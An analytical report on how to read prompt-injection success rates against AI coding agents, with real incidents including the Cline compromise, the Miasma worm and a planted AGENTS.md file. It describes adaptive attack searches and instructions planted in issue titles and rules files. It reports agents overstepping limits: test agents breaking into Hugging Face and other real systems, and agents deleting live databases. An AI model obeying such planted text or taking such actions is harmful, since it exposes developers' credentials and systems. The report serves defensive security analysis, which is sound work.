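In published tests, prompt injection success rates range from 0% to more than 85%. Much of this variation comes from differences between the models and between the attackers. Some of it comes from how success is measured, because some researchers report the share of attempts that worked, while others report the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked.

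### The Trajectory Labs test

The lowest rates come from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, covering the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026. Trajectory Labs ran 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios, which Anthropic had not seen, ten times each against each model. According to Anthropic, an attack counted as successful if it led the agent to do something that would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

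None of the 720 attempts worked against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. With the permission checks and other safeguards off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time when Codex ran with Auto-review and 19.03% of the time in Full Access mode.

The Claude results are mainly evidence about the models and only weak evidence about auto mode. An average of 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160 attempts on three models, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. A fall from two successes to none could easily be chance.

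The Codex results are more informative about safeguards. Successful attacks fell by roughly 70%, from about 137 in 720 attempts to 42. OpenAI had reported that Auto-review refused 99.3% of the main kinds of synthetic injection in its own test, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the attacks were different. Auto-review also examines only actions that would have needed approval anyway, so some of the 42 attacks may never have triggered a review.

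Anthropic acknowledges that the test has limits. The attacks were optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so every model in the results faced them for the first time. Trajectory Labs also connected both products to the web through its own browser tools, which lack the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI build into their browser extensions, so people who use those extensions may be safer than the results imply. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published, so the Codex figures may already have been out of date.

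### What 720 failures can establish

A run of failures can't prove that an attack never works, but it can rule out high success rates. Suppose every attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent. Then:

chance that all 720 attempts fail = (1 − p)^720

This chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.4%. The test therefore gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about one in 240.

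But Trajectory Labs had 72 scenarios, not 720. If a scenario that fails once nearly always fails again, the repeats add little, and the test amounts to 72 observations. The same calculation gives an upper bound of about 4%.

Other results show that successful attacks do cluster in certain scenarios. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's tests, describes a test with Shade, an automated attack tool from the security company Gray Swan. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, and about 45 of the 8,000 attempts (0.56%) succeeded. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, Shade would have succeeded at least once in about 27 scenarios, but it did so in only 13. The right bound for the Trajectory Labs test therefore lies between 0.4% and 4%.

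The Shade results also suggest that ten attempts per scenario is a small number. In the 13 scenarios where Shade succeeded at least once, about one attempt in 58 worked. At that rate, a tester who made ten attempts would miss the weakness about five times in six.

Both bounds apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. The 720 failures don't show how likely a different kind of attack is to succeed.

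### Why 0% and 60–80% can both be right

In August 2026 Johann Rehberger reported that a targeted attack on Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded 60% to 80% of the time, in samples of five runs. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, gives the counts as three, three and four out of five, and adds that Rehberger warned about the small samples.

Three successes in five runs are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Treating all 15 runs as the same attack still leaves a range of 38% to 88%. But even 15% is far above the 4% bound from the Trajectory Labs test, so small samples can't explain the gap.

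The two results differ because they measure different things. Suppose only one of 1,000 possible attacks works, and it works 70% of the time. A tester who picks 72 attacks at random has a 93% chance of missing it, even if they run each one ten times. An attacker who has found the working attack succeeds 70% of the time.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 was the most resistant, with 0.5% of attempts succeeding. But when the researchers reran attacks that had succeeded against a Claude or GPT model, the attacks worked on the same model again at least half the time. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

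Rehberger's attack contradicts the broader conclusion that auto mode makes a successful attack very unlikely whoever the attacker is. It doesn't contradict the 720 failures, because it was not among the 72 scenarios and, under a strict definition, wasn't prompt injection.

Anthropic did not treat Rehberger's report as a vulnerability to fix. According to Crosley, the company replied that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and that the real boundary is operating-system isolation and limits on network access. This is close to Rehberger's own advice, but he considers the reply inconsistent with how Anthropic advertised its 0% result. Crosley thinks the reply and the result are compatible, but that Anthropic should never have marketed the 0% as a property of the product.

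On 1 September Anthropic released a version of Claude Code whose auto mode no longer approves certain risky actions by itself, including attempts to evade network limits. Anthropic did not claim in the release notes that this would have stopped Rehberger's attack.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Testing against a fixed set of attacks was already a problem before auto mode. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. Most of the defences' designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

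One of their methods was an automated search. A language model proposed attacks, another model scored how close each came to working, and the program used the scores to choose which attacks to improve. It could make up to 800 attempts in each scenario. The researchers ran this search on 80 tasks for an AI assistant that handles messages, travel and office work.

The fixed attacks alone understated how vulnerable OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini was. With no added defence, a standard attack from a fixed set never worked on it, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios, typically after about 58 attempts. Against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack succeeded 30% of the time and the search succeeded in every scenario.

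These percentages and the ones from 2026 don't all measure the same thing. The 75% is the share of scenarios in which at least one of up to 800 attempts worked, while the 0.56% for Opus 5 is the share of attempts that worked. Shade broke Opus 5 at least once in 13 of 40 scenarios, or about a third. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one worked in 13 of 37 scenarios.

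Nasr and colleagues also held a contest for human attackers, with $20,000 in prizes. In one scenario, about 0.2% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with a defence in place. But at least one person succeeded in each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The 0.2% rate is relevant to an attacker who has to succeed at the first try, but a company that has to withstand hundreds of determined people should care that every combination was broken.

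These tests gave attackers advantages they may not have in practice. The search received the confidence scores of the filters it was trying to evade, which a customer of Claude Code can't see. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants saw the agent's whole conversation and knew which action they had to provoke. The researchers therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable a model is in a single exchange. But the rates were also lower because many participants were inexperienced and usually had to hide the attack from the user as well as make it work.

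### Attacks that carry over from one model to another

The attacks in the Trajectory Labs test came from work on an older model, so it matters how well attacks carry over from one model to another. Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models. The 44 attacks in this set that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker model from Alibaba, succeeded on Opus 4.5.

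Closely related models shared more weaknesses. Of the attacks taken from other models, only those that had worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded more than 10% of the time on Opus 4.5. Opus 4.7 was therefore a reasonable practice target for testing later Claude models, and it is somewhat reassuring that attacks that worked on it failed on them. But the newer models may still have weaknesses that attackers could not find by practising on Opus 4.7.

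### Where the 85% figure comes from

Maloyan and Namiot's January 2026 review of 78 studies reports a success rate of more than 85% for adaptive attacks against the best available defences. They ran no replication experiments and searched only for papers from 2024 and 2025, so none of their evidence concerns the models that people use now.

Their main source on attacks against defences was the study by Nasr and colleagues. Its automated search covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Mini, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and a version of Llama with extra training against injection. It included no Claude model, and the agents did office work, not coding.

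The review also misreports some of the numbers. It gives a success rate of 89% against a filter called PIGuard, but Nasr and colleagues found at most 71%. It credits them with results for two other filters that weren't among the 12 defences they tested. In its conclusion, 85% is the share of attacks that compromise at least one major platform. That share would include an attack that works on one product and fails on all the others, so it isn't a success rate in the usual sense.

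The mistakes don't overturn the review's general point, because Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they tested. But 85% is not a reliable estimate of the chance that an attack on a current coding agent will succeed.

The review summarises one test of coding tools, AIShellJack. Researchers planted 314 attacks in the files of standing instructions that coding editors load from a project, and the attacks succeeded 41% to 84% of the time. Editors are supposed to obey these files, so attacks succeed more easily there than in a web page. The review rated Claude Code the least vulnerable of five products, partly because it required users to confirm tool use. Auto mode has since replaced most of that confirmation with a classifier.

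### How newer models fare against stronger attacks

In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic cites Nasr and colleagues and warns that fixed sets of attacks can give "a false sense of security". The card reports tests against attackers who refine their methods. The table shows results for coding, where the added safeguard was probes that scan incoming text, and for web browsing, where it was auto mode. The models could reason before acting in all these tests.

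| Setting and model | Attempts that succeeded without safeguards | Scenarios with a success | Attempts that succeeded with safeguards | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Coding, Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |
| Browsing, Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
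| Browsing, Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Browsing, Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Opus 5 resists prompt injection far better than its predecessor. In coding tests, attacks succeeded about one-twelfth as often. This supports the view that training has made injection much harder, and it makes success rates from 2025 a poor guide to current products.

A model that resists attacks in one setting may not resist them in another. Mythos 5 was among the most resistant models in coding, but almost a third of the attempts against it succeeded in the browser test. The two tests also used different attackers and scenarios, so the setting may not account for the whole gap. Still, the coding figure alone isn't enough to judge the risk for a coding agent that also browses the web.

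The browser test is better evidence for auto mode than the Trajectory Labs test, because many attacks got past the models. Against Opus 4.8, about 400 of 1,290 attempts succeeded without safeguards, and only one succeeded with auto mode on. But Anthropic ran the test itself, on its office agent Claude Cowork instead of Claude Code. Anthropic also doesn't report that the attackers could practise against auto mode, as Rehberger could.

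The coding test has a similar gap, because Shade practised on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models before Anthropic used it on Opus 5. Anthropic had also paid people to attack previous models directly when they were new, but in July 2026 it was still setting up that programme for Opus 5.

A separate benchmark supports Trajectory Labs' finding of a gap between companies. Gray Swan and its partners selected 1,130 attacks from a later round of their contest. An attacker using them had a 2.0% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against Opus 5 and a 20.0% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran the comparison but didn't write the attacks.

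### Apollo Research's test of the classifier

The tests of whole agents can't measure how well auto mode's classifier works once the model has fallen for an attack. Apollo Research examined this more directly in a two-week pilot that helped Anthropic cut the classifier's miss rate from 12% to 7%. Some of Apollo's synthetic attacks were attempts to steal data, and others covered a wider range of failures and threats.

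Anthropic reports that, on the attacks Apollo had held back, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it had missed 12% of these attacks before, it would now miss just under 8%.

The classifier's miss rate can be multiplied by the Trajectory Labs result only if the two defences fail independently. In that case, if a model follows 0.09% of planted instructions and the classifier misses 7% of the resulting actions, about one attack in 16,000 should succeed. But Rehberger's attack got past both defences in most of its runs, so the assumption of independence can be badly wrong when an attacker prepares for both at once. Anthropic also points out that the 7% doesn't predict the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed its attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses.

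### The 6,000 emails

The tests so far involved researchers, automated tools or contestants on a special platform, but anyone with an email account could enter Fernando Irarrázaval's challenge to extract a secret from an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders in three days. According to Willison, about 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts by June, and nobody had obtained the secret.

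The assistant's only special protection was a security prompt of about 15 lines. People pretended to be administrators, auditors and the assistant's future self. Irarrázaval found that disguised requests, such as fake support tickets, came closer to working than blunt commands.

Repeated attempts also affect this result. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes, which were hardly independent tests. If each participant counts as one observation, 2,000 failures give 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 670 similar people would succeed. Counting every email separately would lower that limit to one in 2,000.

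The assistant also had more warning than a real target would. After about 500 emails, it noted in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. It began dismissing messages as injection attempts, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Most people made a single attempt and did not build up a conversation. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the assistant would be more dangerous.

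The challenge is good evidence that a capable model with simple instructions can withstand a crowd of mostly casual attackers, but it is weaker evidence about coding agents. Irarrázaval's assistant could follow a blanket rule never to run commands or reveal credentials because of something in an email. A coding agent often has to run commands because of something in a bug report, so it can't follow such a rule.

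## What has happened outside the laboratory

Laboratory tests can't show how often anyone attacks coding agents, so people also cite malicious instructions found in public places, demonstrations by researchers, and attacks that harmed someone. They often count all three together, even though a planted instruction may never reach an agent and a demonstration has no victim. The compromise of Cline in early 2026 is the only case below in which it is clear that a stranger hijacked a coding agent with planted text and that people were harmed as a result.

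### Planted instructions on the public web

In April 2026, Google reported on a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that copies 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Google searched for familiar phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the intent behind each match, and then had people check the results. Most of the initial matches were false alarms, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases.

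Many of the genuine instructions were pranks, such as telling an assistant to change its tone. Others asked assistants to recommend a business or to leave the site alone, and one sent them to a page that never finishes loading. Google found a few attempts to steal data and some commands to delete the reader's files, which it thought unlikely to work. It saw little sign that attackers were using the advanced techniques researchers had published in 2025.

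Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google takes this as a sign of growing interest and expects more and better attacks. But it published no counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) give counts of planted instructions for October 2025 in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of that month's Common Crawl archive, for 3,963 suspicious phrases. They added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines, checked all 31,206 matches, and confirmed 15,387 planted instructions. Of these, 12,075 were in the Common Crawl data, on 9,676 pages, or about one in every 124,000 pages searched.

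Few of the instructions resembled an attack on a developer. In 78% of cases the site's own operator had written the instruction, often to spoil the output of programs that copy the site or to forbid AI companies from training on it. Another 157 contained destructive commands, and only 13 were meant to extract secrets or an assistant's private instructions. Comments and other user contributions, the closest web equivalent to a malicious issue in a code repository, accounted for 1.4% of cases.

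Most of the instructions were also old. Among pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction then. Some of the most common wordings appeared hundreds of times on a single site, so if Google counted pages rather than sites, a few site owners could account for much of the 32% rise it reported.

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether such instructions work by having 13 models summarise 100 of the pages, each in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials (1.6%). The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received only the page's plain text, which gives no sign that a passage was hidden from human readers. For closed commercial models, it was 0.6% across all formats. Some of the low rates reflect failed trials rather than resistance to the instruction, since about a quarter of the trials with the full raw page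 ended in an error, mainly because the page was too long for the model.

These models had no tools, so following an instruction usually meant writing nonsense rather than running a command. The study also covered only known phrases in text. It would have missed instructions that were disguised, placed in images, or shown only to AI visitors, so the researchers call their count a lower bound.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes another search, in which the security company Forcepoint found attempts to get agents with payment access to send money through PayPal. Forcepoint took identical wording on several sites as a sign of organised tools. That may be right for the payment attempts, but shared wording is weak evidence of organised crime. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their cases, and in many of those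 cases site owners were trying to protect their content.

### How web pages differ from what coding agents read

Coding agents look things up on the web, and a prompt injection on a documentation page could compromise one. But much of what they read, such as issues and proposed code changes, reaches them in other ways. Common Crawl skips sites that refuse crawlers and anything behind a login, which includes all private projects.

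An attacker who wants one company's keys can file an issue on that company's project and remove the evidence soon afterwards, so they have little reason to leave instructions on a random page and wait. In the Cline case, the attacker closed the malicious issue and changed its title about five minutes after opening it, so a monthly crawl would almost certainly have missed it.

The scans are therefore reasonable evidence that untargeted traps on websites were rare and crude up to early 2026. The traps may be less dangerous to developers than the scans suggest, because most of the instructions were meant for programs that copy or summarise pages. But the scans provide almost no evidence about attacks aimed at particular software projects.

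### Demonstrations counted as attacks

The claim that attackers have already carried out 21 complex, multi-stage attacks comes from *The Promptware Kill Chain* by Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), including Bruce Schneier, who wrote about attack trees in 1999. They argue that prompt injection has grown into a kind of malware, and they divide an attack into seven stages: getting instructions in front of the model, overcoming its restrictions, exploring the system, surviving into later sessions, receiving new orders, spreading, and achieving the attacker's aim. They examined 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 and reported that at least 21 went through four or more stages.

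The paper's abstract gives the number as 21, its introduction gives 15, and its detailed results add up to 22. All 22 were studies or demonstrations by researchers. The paper names one case of real financial loss, in which someone persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to hand over $47,000 in cryptocurrency. That attack had only three stages, the attacker typed the messages directly, and the money was the prize in a public game that invited such attempts.

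The number of stages in an attack is also a poor guide to its severity. Brodt and colleagues count a malicious email as surviving into later sessions because it stays in the mailbox, where an assistant may read it again. An attack that ran malware on the coding agent Devin's machine had only three stages.

The demonstrations still matter because most of them used products that people rely on. Seven of the 21 cases dated 2025 or January 2026 involved coding assistants. The demonstrations prove that such attacks are possible, but the rise from three cases in 2023 to 12 in 2024 may be due only to more researchers looking for them.

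Huang presents eight cases from April 2025 to June 2026 as "documented incidents". They are real events, but most of them aren't attacks on a victim.

| Case | What happened | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|
| Devin | A researcher's planted issue led the agent to download and run malware | Demonstration |
| Replit | An agent deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes | Agent's own error |
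| Amazon Q | An attacker slipped instructions to wipe computers into an official release | Attack through planted instructions |
| RoguePilot | Researchers used an issue to make GitHub Copilot leak a project's access token | Demonstration |
| Comment and Control | Researchers made three different agents leak data with one technique | Demonstration |
| PocketOS | A Cursor agent deleted a company's live database and its backups | Agent's own error |
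| Mastra | Attackers used a stolen account to publish more than 140 malicious packages | Attack that didn't depend on tricking an agent |
| Claude Code's sandbox | A researcher found two ways around its network limits | Vulnerabilities |

Only the Amazon Q case was a real attack that relied on an agent obeying planted text. The attacker got the text into the product, which had roughly 964,000 installations, through a lapse in code review. Amazon said the commands were too malformed to run in normal conditions. Researchers replied that some did run but caused no damage.

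### The Cline compromise

In December 2025 the maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, set up another agent, Claude Code, to answer issues filed on the project's GitHub page. Claude Code ran on the project's build servers, and anyone with a GitHub account could start it by filing an issue. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) reports that it could also run any command, although sorting issues takes little more than reading them.

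Adnan Khan, a security researcher, privately reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. Khan tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February but received only a ticket number. On 9 February Khan published the flaw, and Cline fixed it within about half an hour.

By then someone had exploited the vulnerability. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An unknown person had filed the issue on 28 January with instructions to the agent in its title. This person had apparently copied Khan's method, since Khan had tested it on a public copy of the project. Bargury concludes that the same person stole Cline's publishing credentials.

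On 17 February, someone used one of those credentials to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. According to The Hacker News (2026), it was available for about eight hours. Anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent they hadn't asked for.

Prompt injection gave the attacker a way in. It let a stranger run code inside Cline's build system, which Khan says attackers could previously reach only by routes such as contributing code or compromising a maintainer. But the attack also needed several ordinary weaknesses:

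- The job that handled issues shared a store of reusable files with the job that published nightly test versions. As Willison (2026) explained, this let an attacker who controlled the first job steal the second job's credentials.
- The credentials for test versions could also publish finished ones.
- Nobody acted on Khan's report during the four weeks before the attack.
- When Cline replaced its credentials in February, it deleted the wrong one and left the stolen one working. An anonymous person told Khan the next day that stolen credentials still worked. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had replaced them all.

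Correcting any one of these would probably have prevented the altered release. The attack needed the injection, but the injection was far from enough on its own. The same GitHub account had targeted a project of the software company New Relic the day before, using a conventional flaw that involved no AI model. Bargury takes this as a sign that the attacker was a bug hunter looking for any way into build systems.

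The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant of the 13 models in Dziemian and colleagues' contest, yet it followed the planted instructions in all of Khan's tests. One likely reason is that Cline's setup pasted the issue's title directly into the request, so the model received a stranger's words as part of its user's instructions. Training it to disregard instructions in tool output would therefore have helped little. The planted text also resembled a routine setup step, as in the attack Willison imagined, because it told the agent to install a package before starting work.

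LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an estimate of about 4,000 downloads, but the number of affected developers may be smaller because automated systems also download packages. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) stresses that OpenClaw is a legitimate project and that the release contained no malicious code, but OSV's public vulnerability record, *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), lists the release as malicious. Installing a powerful agent on people's machines without their consent is a real harm, though neither Cline nor Khan reports that it led to stolen data or damaged files.

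The same attack could have done far more harm. Khan found that the exposed credentials could also be used to publish Cline's editor extension, which had been installed more than five million times and updates automatically for many users. Bargury thinks the attacker only wanted to prove a point, in which case the attacker's restraint protected developers more than any safeguard did.

### The Miasma worm

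Miasma, a worm that spread in June 2026 through npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, did much more damage than the Cline attack. Tenable's *What the Miasma campaign reveals about the new supply chain threat model* traces it to a stolen credential belonging to a Red Hat employee. A monitoring firm had spotted the credential in criminals' records on 13 April, seven weeks before attackers used it to publish malicious versions of 32 Red Hat packages. The worm collected more credentials from machines that installed these packages and used them to infect others. Within five days it had reached at least 89 packages, and GitHub had disabled 73 Microsoft repositories.

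Later waves of the attacks involved coding agents. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) examined projects to which the worm had added a malicious program and five ways of starting it. In Claude Code and Gemini CLI, a hook (a command that the harness runs automatically) starts the program whenever a session begins. VS Code starts it when a developer opens the folder, and running the project's tests also starts it. Only the trigger for Cursor is a prompt injection, a project rule with an instruction for the agent to run the program.

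The worm spread through stolen credentials, and four of its five triggers would have worked even if every model ignored planted instructions, so prompt injection was not decisive. SafeDep hasn't confirmed how the attackers got into the projects it examined, but considers a stolen access token the most likely explanation.

Most of the files Miasma added contain plain commands, as the copies SafeDep reproduces show. Tenable describes them as hidden instructions that alter an assistant's behaviour, which makes Miasma sound like a prompt injection campaign. Training a model to resist injection can't stop a hook, because the model never decides whether to run it. Running the whole agent in a container would limit the damage from both hooks and injected instructions.

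Related malware uses prompt injection, but usually after the attacker has gained access. According to Dataminr, the published source code of Miasma targets 15 coding agents and can write hooks and planted instructions into their settings. *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) describes a successor that needs one stolen token to put such files in every project its victim can change. In a separate npm campaign, Endor Labs found malware that connected coding assistants to a malicious MCP server and then used prompt injection on them. The malware was already running on the victim's machine by then, so the injection extended an existing attack.

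### The file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026 Forever Security, a company that monitors AI agents for its customers, reported a case in which prompt injection may have been the decisive step. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes how the company found an instruction file for coding agents in a customer's Downloads folder. Most of the file looked like ordinary engineering notes, but a section near the end contained instructions to install a package known to be malicious. Forever Security says it blocked the installation before any code ran.

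Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever Security showed that a web page can save such a file to the Downloads folder without a click, though most browsers display a notification. If the file arrived that way, the attacker had no other access to the machine and depended on an agent reading the file and following its instructions. But if malware already on the machine wrote the file, the injection would have added much less to what the attacker could already do.

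It is also unclear what a completed installation would have done. The campaign behind the package delivers malware to Windows computers, while the planted file relied on a program found on Macs.

In the company's own tests, the file hijacked OpenAI's Codex more than 90% of the time. A different file, which the company wrote itself, made Claude Code leak a login token in about half of attempts. These rates, like AIShellJack's, are for files that agents are meant to obey, not for web pages or issues. David could not check Forever Security's claim that about half of its customers run a coding agent in their Downloads folder. If the claim is roughly right, many developers could avoid this attack by starting their agents in a different folder.

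### Agents that attacked without an attacker

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Independent evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. None of these incidents counts as a prompt injection, because no outsider directed the agents. But they weaken the case for relying on isolation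 that nobody has checked, because both companies believed their agents were cut off from the systems they attacked.

### Missing cases and exaggerated ones

The Cline case suggests that an attack could easily stay hidden. Khan, an outsider, noticed suspicious failures in Cline's build records from late January, before Cline had answered the first report. Bargury could recover the malicious issue only because a public archive had kept a copy, and private projects have no such archive. The attacker revealed the theft by publishing an obvious change, and might have escaped notice by using the stolen credentials quietly.

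Vendors don't always announce flaws either. According to Huang, Anthropic fixed both Claude Code sandbox flaws without a security advisory or a note in its changelog. Users therefore had no way to know they should check whether anyone had exploited the flaws.

Other pressures make the problem look bigger, since much of the information about these cases comes from companies that sell protection. Forever Security reported an attack that its own product had blocked, and Tenable recommends its own software in its article on Miasma. A security company has more to gain from reporting an attack than from reporting that there were few, though this doesn't make the findings false.

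Publicity can also make one event look like several. The AI Incident Database groups at least four accounts of the Cline compromise in a single entry, but someone counting headlines would count it repeatedly. Combining categories can also distort counts. Huang cites Phoenix Security, which found attack methods specific to coding agents in at least 14 of 59 malicious-package campaigns. That figure includes both planted instructions and hooks, so it isn't a count of prompt injections.

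Attacks like Cline's could be common only if under-reporting were severe. Even if only one in ten became public, there would have been about ten, which is few compared with the millions of developers who use these tools. But the number of attacks is a poor measure of the risk, because an attacker with one stolen credential can reach millions of machines. If the Cline attack had installed a harmful program instead of OpenClaw, and had done so through the editor extension instead of the command-line version, it alone might have been the disaster Willison predicted for 2026.

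## Whether analysts using the same method reach the same judgment

When an analyst rates a threat to a coding agent as High, a developer needs to know whether a second analyst using the same method would give the same rating. If their ratings differ, the rating may depend more on the analyst than on the agent. Researchers have tested this by giving several people the same cases and comparing their answers. Agreement ranged from barely better than chance to almost complete. In the study with the most agreement, the researchers had settled several disputed questions about prompt injection in advance.

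### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases on which two people give the same answer. It can mislead when most answers fall in one category. Suppose two analysts rate 100 threats as High or Medium. They both rate 90 of them High and disagree on the other ten, of which each analyst rates five Medium. Their raw agreement is 90%, but they never agree that a threat is Medium, so their ratings wouldn't help someone decide which threats could wait.

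Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Each analyst in the example rates 95% of the threats High. If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would agree on 90.5% of the threats (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). Kappa is therefore about −0.05, slightly worse than chance.

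Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction but starts from the disagreements:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

In the example it also comes to about −0.05. Unlike Cohen's kappa, it works with more than two raters and with cases that only some of them rated.

Gwet's AC2 assumes that people guess only on hard cases, which are probably rare if nearly all the answers are the same. In the example, it estimates chance agreement at only 9.5% (2 × 0.95 × 0.05), which gives a coefficient of 0.89. The same ratings can therefore score −0.05 or 0.89, depending on the coefficient used. Kappa and alpha are low because the analysts don't agree on which threats are Medium, while AC2 is high because they rarely disagree overall. Both facts are relevant, so a high AC2 alone is not enough to judge a method.

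All three statistics can also count near misses as partial agreement. On a four-level scale, a difference of one level counts as a third of the worst possible disagreement with linear weights and a ninth with quadratic weights.

### How CVSS users scored the same flaws

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who use CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. Each participant scored four of eight real flaws with version 3.1. One flaw, in the online course platform Open edX, let an attacker upload an image file containing hidden code that would run in the browser of anyone who visited the affected page. The table shows how 97 participants scored this flaw, according to *CVSS – Main Survey – Results*, the data file that accompanies the study.

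| Input | Votes | Answer in the US vulnerability database |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker can strike from | Network 88, local 7, adjacent network 1, physical access 1 | Network |
| Complexity of the attack | Low 88, high 9 | Low |
| Access the attacker needs beforehand | Low 71, none 24, high 2 | Low |
| Involvement of another person | Required 57, none 40 | Required |
| Scope (whether the harm spreads beyond the flawed component) | No 59, yes 38 | Yes |
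| Loss of confidentiality | High 46, low 42, none 9 | Low |
| Loss of integrity | High 48, low 44, none 5 | Low |
| Loss of availability | None 45, low 29, high 23 | None |
| Resulting severity | Medium 44, High 37, Critical 12, Low 3, None 1 | Medium |

Two participants picked at random would have put this flaw in the same severity band only 36% of the time.

Wunder and colleagues focused on three inputs that experienced users had described as troublesome. One was whether the attack needs another person to act. The official guidance counts visiting the affected page as an action, but 40 of the 97 participants did not. The same question arises for coding agents, because a developer who asks an agent to fix a malicious issue has acted, but not in an unusual way. CVSS 4.0 has since added an intermediate answer, passive interaction, which Aviv and colleagues chose when they scored text that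 poisons an agent's context.

Participants also disagreed about where the attacker attacks from. For a flaw in Adobe Acrobat triggered by a malformed PDF, 59 answered "local", because the file does its damage once it is on the computer, and 39 answered "network", because the file usually arrives over the internet. The official answer is "local". For a similar flaw in the Chrome browser, however, it is "network", and the guidance explaining the difference is spread over several documents.

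The worst results were for scope. For each of the five flaws on which the researchers tested this input, about 60% of participants said the harm stayed within the flawed component, although the correct answer differed from flaw to flaw. The votes therefore provide almost no information about the flaws. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses". CVSS 4.0 replaced scope with separate ratings of the harm to other systems.

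In the survey, 169 of the 196 participants agreed that CVSS scores depend on who calculates them, but about three-quarters found CVSS useful for managing vulnerabilities.

### The same people nine months later

Nine months after the first survey, 59 of the participants rescored two flaws they had already scored, mixed with two they had not seen. Of these participants, 68% changed the severity band of at least one flaw. In total, 51 of the 118 repeated ratings (43%) changed. Of those, 27 went up and 24 went down, so the participants had not simply become stricter or more lenient.

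Analysts may disagree because they hold different views or because each person's answers vary from one day to the next, and the follow-up helps separate these two reasons. On the four flaws in the follow-up, the same person gave the same band 57% of the time. Based on the vote counts from the main survey, two different people would have done so about 42% of the time. If people had differed from each other only as much as they differed from themselves, about three-quarters of the disagreement would have remained. This is a rough estimate because the follow-up was small and its participants were volunteers, but it suggests that two analysts who rate a threat differently may not hold different opinions about it.

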